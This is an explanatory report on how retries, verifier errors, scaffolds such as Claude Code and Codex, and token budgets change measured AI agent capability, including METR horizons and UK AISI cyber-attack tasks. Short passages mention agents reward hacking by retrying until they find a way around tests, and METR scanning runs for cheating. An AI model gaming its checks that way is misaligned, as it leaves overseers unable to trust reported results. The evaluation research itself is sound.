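Each additional task completed on the fourth attempt costs $10.14, compared with an average of $1.32 per completion. An operator deciding whether to allow a fourth attempt should compare the value of a completed task with the higher figure. That may still be a bargain, since $10.14 would pay for only a few minutes of a programmer's time. But the fourth attempt raises the completion rate by just 1.5 percentage points, so it does little to extend what the agent can do.

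Huang repeated the analysis on two other collections of runs. For twelve combinations of weaker coding models, scaffolds and settings, also on SWE-bench Verified, four attempts typically raised the cost per completion by 77%. For four Claude and GPT-5.2 configurations on 164 simulated customer-service tasks, the typical increase was 24%. The cost per completion rose in all three collections, but two of them use the same 500 tasks, so they are not separate evidence about other kinds of work.

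The $10.14 price of the fourth attempt is uncertain because it depends on few tasks. In the replay, a fourth attempt can add a completion only if the first three failed, so the task must have exactly one success in its four runs. The completion rates imply about 30 such tasks among the 500. Huang gives no error bar for the price.

### How far six attempts move the horizon

The same completion rates show that GPT-5 failed all four runs on 30% of the SWE-bench tasks, succeeded in all four on about 46%, and had mixed results on the remaining 24%. METR found a similar split with other tasks and another scaffold.

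*Intraclass correlation* measures this consistency as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers report it along with an agent's score. For results that are either success or failure, it equals Var(P) / (m(1 − m)). It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if the agent either always or never completes each task. GPT-5's first two completion rates in OpenHands give a variance of 0.177 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.73.

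METR's figures give almost the same number. A beta distribution, the usual model for a probability that varies from item to item, has an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 when its spread of chances matches METR's thirds. If tasks of every length are as mixed as this, requiring only one success in six attempts would raise GPT-5's 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 5 hours. Requiring all six to succeed would lower it to about an hour. Each change is a factor of a little over 2, compared with 12.5 if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

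This estimate is rough because nobody has published the split for GPT-5 at much longer task lengths, where heterogeneity may differ. But it is probably closer to the truth than 28 hours, since even METR's composite agent reached only about 10 hours, under far more generous terms than six tries by one model.

### When every attempt has to succeed

The largest recent set of repeated runs is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It covers three open models, two scaffolds and two settings for how randomly a model picks its words. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

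Ten runs are enough to estimate pass@5 and pass^5 without assuming that tasks are equally hard. Suppose an agent succeeded at a task in three runs out of ten. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give only 83%. Because the agent succeeded just three times, no choice of five runs consists entirely of successes, so the estimated pass^5 is zero. Averaging these estimates over all 500 tasks gives the benchmark figures.

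| Agent and tasks | One attempt | At least one of k succeeds | Same, if tasks were equally hard | All k succeed | Same, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR tasks of 90 min to 3 h, k = 6 | about 50% | 67% | 98% | 33% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified, k = 4 | 59.7% | 70.0% | 97% | about 46% | 13% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified, k = 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |
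| DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified, k = 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

In every row, retries help much less, and agents repeat their successes far more often, than they would if attempts were independent. Luck still affects the results. DeepSWE-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for coding, solves over half the tasks on at least one of five attempts but fewer than one in six on all five. The larger Devstral-2 is more consistent.

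Bjarnason and colleagues traced this luck to small differences early in a run. In one example, two runs of the same model on the same task produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one run searched for a particular piece of code, while the other looked through the project more widely. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. The researchers had set the randomness to zero for both runs, but small numerical differences in the software that runs a model can still change its output. Benchmark scores from a single run per task are therefore noisy. Over ten repetitions, each combination's score on the full benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

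A high pass^k matters to anyone who runs an agent on the same job every night, but it is much less informative about a project made up of different jobs. GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon. Given six unrelated tasks of that length, it would complete all of them only about 1.6% of the time. The gap arises because GPT-5's chance of success varies from task to task, which makes repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result but has no such effect across randomly drawn tasks.

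The same distinction applies to someone who needs only one success. Six attempts at one randomly chosen task would produce at least one success about 67% of the time, while one attempt at each of six unrelated tasks would do so about 98% of the time. An attacker who can choose among many targets therefore gains much more from repeated attempts than one who must break into a particular system.

### Retrying with feedback

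In the retries described so far, the agent learned nothing from its earlier failures. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested retries in which a model sees its earlier answers and some feedback on them before trying again, up to K attempts in total. They compared this with the same number of blind retries, using 16 models and seven sets of tasks.

Feedback made the greatest difference on a set of tasks that require a model to apply specialist instructions. No model solved more than about 14% of these tasks with up to five attempts without feedback, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% when it received criticism after each failure. An agent that fails a task every time it starts afresh may therefore be able to complete it if someone points out the mistake.

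The content of the feedback matters more than the chance to revise. The same tasks have several requirements each, so Yen and colleagues could count how many requirements a model missed at first but met later. Blind retries fixed 36.5% of the missed requirements. Telling the model only that it had failed fixed 34.4%, and criticism from another model that had not seen the marking scheme fixed 36.8%. When the critic had seen the marking scheme, the figure rose to 73.8%. These results come from five models on 30 tasks each, but the gap is too large to be noise. Much of the improvement came from information that the agent did not have and could not easily work out, so feedback from a critic who knows the marking scheme is more like help from a supervisor than a second attempt.

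Some models can do without such a critic on programming tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told only that its code had failed, it worked out why, and its success rate over five attempts was 17 to 26 percentage points higher than with blind retries. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same information changed the rate by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions. Revisions that dealt with every criticism still often failed because models also broke things that had worked before.

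Using feedback is a separate ability from benefiting from blind retries. Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, the gains from feedback and from blind retries had a correlation of −0.08. An agent's pass@k therefore doesn't predict how well it will do in a workplace where someone reviews its work.

An agent already gets some feedback from error messages within a single attempt. More tokens let it spend longer correcting its work, which is a different use of computing power from starting again.

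### When the verifier makes mistakes

Retries are useful only if something can recognise a success. In a benchmark, the tests define success, but an operator has to rely on whatever tests, model or person is available to check the work. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly in 10% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts all correct work but also 5% of incorrect work. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 incorrect ones, so 69% of the 145 accepted results are correct.

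More attempts cannot raise that share. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a correct result when the operator makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted results at random:

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, correct or not. In the example, a is 0.10 and s is 0.145. The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and a/s is the share of accepted work that is correct. Ten attempts give a 55% chance of a correct submission and thirty give 68%, but the chance can't exceed 69% however many attempts are made. With a perfect verifier, the figures would be 65% and 96%, and more attempts would keep raising the chance toward 100%.

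The ceiling is lowest on the hardest tasks. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, about five sixths of the work the same verifier accepted would be wrong. Retrying makes this worse, because the tasks that remain after several failures are mostly hard. GPT-5's fourth attempts on SWE-bench Verified succeeded about 5% of the time. At that rate, a verifier that passed 5% of failures would accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. Huang's calculation assumes the verifier is always correct, so the real cost of the last completions could be well above $10.14.

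*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the problem on short programming exercises. Models retried until their code passed the exercise's original tests, and the accepted code was then checked with much more thorough tests. Accepted code from weaker models was wrong more often, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The paper also calculated that when a wrong submission does harm, the best number of attempts is often five or fewer, even if computing is free, and can be zero for a weak model.

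Better models still need good tests. When GPT-4o got one of these exercises wrong, its code passed the original tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a much weaker model, Vicuna-7B. Iyengar found the same pattern across 17 models. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so more of their accepted code is correct, but a larger share of the mistakes they do make gets past the tests.

Asking several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine judgements raised the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

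A strict verifier can also reject correct solutions. Iyengar examined a coding agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. When a language model screened the agent's solutions and rejected any it rated below 50% likely to be correct, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace the correct solutions it lost. Screening was worthwhile only with two or more attempts, and the best threshold grew stricter as the number of attempts increased.

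Retries also make reward hacking more likely, because an agent that can retry until the tests pass gets another chance to find a way around them with each attempt. METR has several people review suspicious runs, a safeguard that most operators lack.

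## Scaffolds: Claude Code and Codex against METR's own software

METR does most of its measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Programmers more often use commercial ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If these tools let a model complete much longer tasks, METR's published horizons are too short. METR tested this on two models in February 2026 and found no clear advantage for either tool over its usual scaffolds.

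### How each scaffold chooses the next action

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result, much like the Modular scaffold that METR used for early models. Codex works almost the same way but gives the model a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main loop is also simple, but the model can start subagents, separate instances with a narrower job, to search code or plan the next steps. Both commercial tools have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also optimised its tool for its own models.

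Triframe has the model choose among six of its own candidate commands for each action, which makes every step a small best-of-n. The benefit could compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions, any wrong decision ruins it, and the model gets each one right 96.6% of the time. The model then succeeds in about half of its attempts (0.966^20 ≈ 0.50). If rating the candidates halved the number of wrong decisions, the success rate would rise to 71%, and METR would still count each try as one attempt.

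Choosing among six candidate commands is less powerful than retrying the whole task. The model rates the candidates before the command runs, so it cannot use a verifier's judgement of the finished work. It may also overlook a mistake that all six share. The extra candidates also use more tokens, especially if the scaffold cannot ask for several in one request. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked that option, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action with that model.

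### The February 2026 comparison

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its new task suite, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary tests had suggested that, of METR's own two scaffolds, ReAct worked better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe worked better for GPT-5.

METR connected the two tools to its testing system with existing software wrappers. It made two small changes so that the agent received messages about how many tokens it had left and the wrapper retried any model request that timed out. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of scaffold.

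METR then looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and read the transcripts for signs of technical faults. In some cases the scoring program had rejected a correct answer because it contained an extra space or line break, and METR re-scored those runs. This check could only raise the commercial tools' scores. METR also used a language model to scan all the runs for cheating and reviewed the ones it flagged.

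Equal token budgets can still disadvantage a scaffold that wastes tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. To check for this problem, METR recalculated each agent's score as if every run had stopped at a lower token limit. The score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR retested the agent with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

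### What 50.7% and 14.5% can rule out

METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, the resampling method behind its error bars. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the resamples, which favours neither scaffold. For GPT-5, Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5% of the resamples. This favours Triframe but falls well short of the usual standard of significance, which would require a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

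These percentages show how often one scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much. If the differences across resamples roughly follow a bell curve, 50.7% means the estimated difference for Opus 4.5 is almost zero, and 14.5% means the estimated horizon for GPT-5 is about one standard error shorter in Codex than in Triframe. How large the real differences could be depends on the standard error. If it were a factor of 1.3, for example, the data for Opus 4.5 would be compatible with a horizon up to 1.7 times as long in either Claude Code or ReAct as in the other. The data for GPT-5 would be compatible with a horizon in Codex anywhere from less than half as long as in Triframe to about 27% longer.

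METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models. In earlier tests, it saw no major improvements from using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. It had also estimated a horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, although it could not use exactly the same tasks for both. If commercial tools had a large advantage across METR's tasks, at least one of these tests would probably have shown it.

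Claude Code and Codex might still show a moderate advantage with a better setup. METR described its wrappers as rough and thought that telling the agents not to give up early could help somewhat. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex, though it doubted that switching models would more than double the horizon.

### The gains that users report

Critics of METR find the result hard to reconcile with programmers' experience. Many programmers felt that AI tools became far more useful during 2025, and they credited improvements in Claude Code and Codex as much as new models. These critics think METR's chart has understated what the best available systems can do ever since those tools came out.

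Besides pointing to its measurements, METR replies that people mostly use these tools interactively and often check on the work, whereas nobody helps during a horizon test. Some of the failures it saw fit this explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a user, though there was none, and offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git", which a programmer could have accepted. In another run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A programmer could have told it to try something else.

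METR and its critics may both be right, because a tool can save a programmer hours without lengthening the tasks that the model can complete alone. METR's comparison measured only whether the tools lengthened those tasks. Users' experience doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, since new models and new versions of the tools often came out together.

Evaluators also have a practical reason to keep their own scaffolds. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, avoids commercial ones because nobody can reproduce a score once an update changes the scaffold. METR, however, considers Claude Code and Codex when it chooses a scaffold for each new model using a small set of development tasks, according to its methods page.

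### Different scaffolds or just more attempts?

Some studies seem to show that scaffolds matter a great deal. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 of these were solved by every scaffold. Hao and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold missed 37 issues that the same model could solve with another scaffold.

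But five scaffolds also mean five attempts, and the best scaffold might have solved some of the 37 issues on a second try. The study did not rerun any scaffold. The numbers of issues missed imply that the average scaffold in *ReCreate* solved about 39% of all the issues tested. At least one of the five scaffolds solved 61%, and all five solved 17%. For a rough comparison, in repeated SWE-bench Verified runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-Preview attempted each task five times in one unchanged scaffold. It solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once and 16% all five times. The models and tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that extra attempts could account for most of the 37 issues.

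*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024), an older study, did include reruns. It found that ten different agents together solved more distinct issues than ten runs of a single agent. Extra attempts therefore don't explain the whole gain, but the agents were complete systems that may have differed in model as well as scaffold.

Liu and Han (2026) did the most direct test in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another common word for a scaffold). They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, switching scaffolds changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

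If each scaffold reliably solved certain tasks that the other didn't, it should succeed on the same tasks in a second run. Liu and Han checked this for two of the models by looking at tasks where exactly one of two scaffolds succeeded in each run. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five cases and a different one succeeded the second time in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

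They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 percentage points. Differences too small to matter on a leaderboard can still shift a horizon noticeably. On METR's curve with a shared slope, going from 50% to 55% success lengthens the horizon by about 27%.

### Cases in which the scaffold mattered

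Liu and Han did find some real effects, but they depended on the model, so a ranking of scaffolds based on one model may be wrong for another. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue when a long response hit the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

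The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, compares Claude Code with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks, out of 45 |
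|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

These are single runs, so the deficit of four tasks for Opus 4.1 could be luck. The gain of 16 tasks for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be luck. In Liu and Han's 45-task set, repeating a run never changed the number of successes by more than three. Claude Code also achieved its higher score with Opus 4.5 at a lower cost. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists its run at $87, compared with more than $150 for CORE-Agent.

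An equally large improvement in the odds of success on METR's tasks would make the horizon about 6.5 times as long, and METR's comparison would almost certainly have detected that. Yet both studies tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The most likely explanation is that CORE-Agent held the model back. Opus 4.5 scored lower in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1 did, and the leaderboard team suggests that detailed instructions written for weaker models may have interfered. A simple loop like ReAct gives the model few instructions that could hinder it, so there is less for a better scaffold to fix. Another possibility is that Anthropic had trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code.

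Poor integration can lower a score even more than poor instructions. Liu and Han cite a benchmark in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when its developers connected it with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. METR's result therefore depends heavily on its search for technical faults.

Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison exaggerates the trend because it covers fewer scaffolds for the newer models, whose higher scores also leave less room for improvement.

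Large gaps between scaffolds still occur with recent models on other kinds of work. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as finding information, comparing options and making plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of them in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. Luck could account for a few of these tasks, but probably not for the whole gap between Codex and Qwen Code.

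Elaborate scaffolds can also beat commercial ones at coding. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) tests a scaffold in which several agents work together and one checks the proposed fix. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold solved 82 tasks that Claude Code missed and missed 36 that Claude Code solved. Chance alone would split these 118 tasks about evenly, so the new scaffold was almost certainly better with this model. Its advantage could have come from its design or from additional model calls.

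### Unfamiliar environments

METR's tasks resemble work that models have often seen in training, and a scaffold might help more with less familiar work. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested one agent built on Codex, with the same code and tools, in three settings: ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player must discover; a series of mazes; and ordinary command-line tasks.

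Rodionov then changed a single instruction, encouraging the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. Whenever it stopped, a program reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, but gave no advice about the task. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, this raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Maze scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, while results on the command-line tasks changed little. GPT-5's tendency to hand work back to an absent user may therefore hurt its results less if the scaffold replies automatically.

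An agent with software designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, even though that software contained no extra information about the rules. Part of its advantage came from restarting games properly. The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart, but when Rodionov made the program restart games automatically, the gap shrank by 34 to 60%. Models evidently do not always follow a useful procedure they have been told about.

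The higher-scoring agents also used more tokens. Rodionov did not compare the agents at equal token use, so the gains may come partly from longer thinking rather than better organisation.

### Open-ended AI research

On long AI research and development tasks, the choice of scaffold seems to affect consistency more than peak performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in Claude Code, OpenCode and their developers' own scaffolds. The best result from three runs never differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of three runs varied more for one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which scored 0.055 higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code. The choice of scaffold might therefore matter more to a user who relies on a single run than to one who keeps the best of several.

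Those tasks have automatic scores. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of answering the central question of an unpublished research paper and writing up the result. The unpublished paper's authors then reviewed the write-up. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two such questions in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing power for experiments. It completed the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of its papers.

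The agents settled on an approach too early, tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when those tests failed. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a scaffold that didn't let the agent start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. One agent still settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned to explore for 42.

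To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so a fault specific to OpenClaw is an unlikely explanation. However, the model and the scaffold changed together, so the test does not isolate the effect of either. *ResearchGym* (2026) found similar bottlenecks on AI research tasks in Claude Code and Codex, but it has the same limitation because it ran a different model in each.

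The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is also thin, with only five runs, two of them pilots. Neither Codex nor OpenClaw was designed for research, and many of the paper's co-authors thought a better scaffold or model might improve the results. A larger budget alone would probably not have made the two main runs succeed, since both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

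## Token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

Agents that attack computer systems make good use of extra tokens, unlike the research agents that left more than half their budget unused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the token limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the 80% horizon at the frontier then rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

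### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 50 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 5 million each. In a long attempt, the agent keeps what it has learned, so it can explore, notice a mistake and fix it. Short attempts start afresh, which helps if an early mistake tends to ruin a run, but each may end before the agent makes any progress. Researchers call the first approach serial scaling and the second parallel scaling.

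McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using one simple scaffold. These budgets allow far more text than a model can read at once, so whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary. The table gives averages over the models. The gain is the improvement from the largest budget evaluators typically use to the limit in this study.

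| Benchmark | Budget raised from and to (tokens) | Gain in points | One attempt with the full budget | At least one success in ten attempts sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
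| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten short attempts did better than one long attempt on every benchmark, but mainly on the exam and health questions, where a model can write a complete answer in a few thousand tokens. On the other three, the agent has to work in a computing environment, and ten attempts did better only when the total budget reached many millions of tokens. The last column also overstates the benefit of short attempts, since in practice somebody would have to pick out the successful one.

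Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found a similar advantage for long attempts in competitive programming, where, at every budget, a model that repeatedly checked and revised one solution beat a model that wrote separate solutions. The best results came from doing both, with up to 16 separate lines of work and 16 rounds of revision in each.

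*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found a point beyond which continuing a run improved the work no faster than starting new runs. Knowing roughly where that point lies can help an operator decide how many runs to start and how long to let each continue.

### How AISI handled the token limit

AISI's main cyber suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks. The agent has to find a weakness in a system, such as a website or an encryption scheme, and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. McFadyen and colleagues describe 71 such tasks. AISI gave ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agents learned whether they had succeeded but received no hints about partial progress. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and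 relied on expert estimates for the rest.

A set of long runs also provides results for every smaller budget. If an agent captures the flag after 7 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at any limit below 7 million and as a success at any limit above it. Averaging over runs gives the success rate at budget B:

S(B) = (number of runs that succeeded within B tokens) / (number of runs)

AISI fitted a logistic curve, with a penalty like the one METR used until March, to success rates cut off in this way. It could then calculate a separate horizon for each budget B. A run that has not succeeded by 50 million tokens counts as a failure at every budget, even if the agent was close to succeeding.

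Giving an agent a small token budget from the start differs slightly from cutting off a long run afterwards, because an agent that can track its remaining tokens may hurry as they run out. METR looks for this in its own data, since an agent short of tokens might "panic" and submit many of its solutions right at the end.

### From two hours to fourteen

AISI and the security company Irregular published AISI's first evidence, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in March 2026. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before. AISI saw no sign that the gains were about to stop.

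In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the steady rise by looking at tasks one at a time. In a long attempt, an agent's chance of solving a given task tends to stay low up to a certain token budget, then climb quickly over a fairly narrow range. That budget differs from task to task, so the average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly.

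Short independent attempts behave differently. If each has the same small chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is about 1 − e^(−pk). This reaches 10% when pk is 0.105 and 90% when pk is 2.3, so a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many attempts as a 10% chance. An evaluator therefore cannot use the pass@k of short attempts to work out what one long attempt would achieve.

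Several groups have measured horizons at more than one token budget. According to The Decoder, a separate cyber study by Lyptus Research found a slightly stronger effect for each doubling of the budget. The last column is calculated from the reported horizons.

| Agent and tasks | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Growth in horizon per doubling of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks, frontier trend, 80% horizon | 2.5M: about 2 h | 50M: about 14 h | 1.6 times |
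| AISI cyber tasks, one recent model, 80% horizon | 2.5M: about 40 min | 50M: about 4 h | 1.5 times |
| Lyptus cyber tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% horizon | 2M: 3.1 h | 10M: 10.5 h | 1.7 times |
| METR software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 8M | 32M: barely changed | about 1 |

The 14-hour figure is the least certain number in the table. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* listed the suite's longest task at 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said there that it kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for their horizons to be calculated. A penalised fit still returns a number when an agent solves nearly every task, but that number depends heavily on the penalty.

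Claude Mythos Preview had also completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. For these two models, the extra tokens must have helped almost entirely on tasks under eight hours. Better results on those tasks can still lengthen an 80% horizon a great deal, as METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 showed, but they are not direct evidence about 14-hour tasks.

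AISI has better evidence about long tasks from its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks in many steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on AISI's ranges when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The networks are small and undefended, so real attacks would be harder.

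### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's. The number of tokens rose with task length in both sets, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If N₁ is the number of tokens needed for a one-hour task, a task of t hours needs

N(t) = N₁ × t^a

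A 16-hour task needs about 7 times as many tokens as a one-hour task if a is 0.7, and 16 times as many if a is 1.

Now suppose the evaluator stops every attempt at B tokens. The longest task the agent can afford is

t = (B/N₁)^(1/a)

If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and a is 1, a limit of 2.5 million stops the agent on tasks longer than an hour and a quarter, while a limit of 50 million lets it work on tasks of up to 25 hours. Token use on individual tasks differs widely from the average, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Because the limit cuts off long tasks first and still allows a full attempt at short ones, the results look just like those of an agent that lacks the ability to do long tasks.

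The exact exponent is uncertain. AISI illustrates its power law with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions and a week of work that takes billions. Tokens grow faster than time in that example, which would put a well above 1. The published range may instead describe how task length grows with tokens. If so, a budget 20 times larger would make the tasks that fit within it 8 to 20 times longer, which is close to the sevenfold increase AISI observed. The formula above would predict an increase of at least 20 times, and failures unrelated to the token limit would have to explain the difference.

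A token limit also changes how fast the horizon seems to grow. In a hypothetical example, the best agents' horizon with unlimited tokens doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 16 hours in sixteen months. The limit at first allows tasks of up to 2 hours. Agents also halve the tokens they need for a given task every eight months. If the tokens needed are proportional to task length (a = 1), the longest task the limit allows grows to 8 hours over the same period.

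| Month | Horizon with unlimited tokens | Longest affordable task | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 2 h | 1 h |
| 4 | 2 h | 2.8 h | 2 h |
| 8 | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| 12 | 8 h | 5.7 h | 5.7 h |
| 16 | 16 h | 8 h | 8 h |

The measured horizon doubles every 5.3 months on average instead of every four. After month eight, it tracks only how quickly the agents reduce their token use, not their ability to do long tasks.

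For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in task horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time at the lower budget from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. The 60% figure is based on a small number of models and on horizons close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

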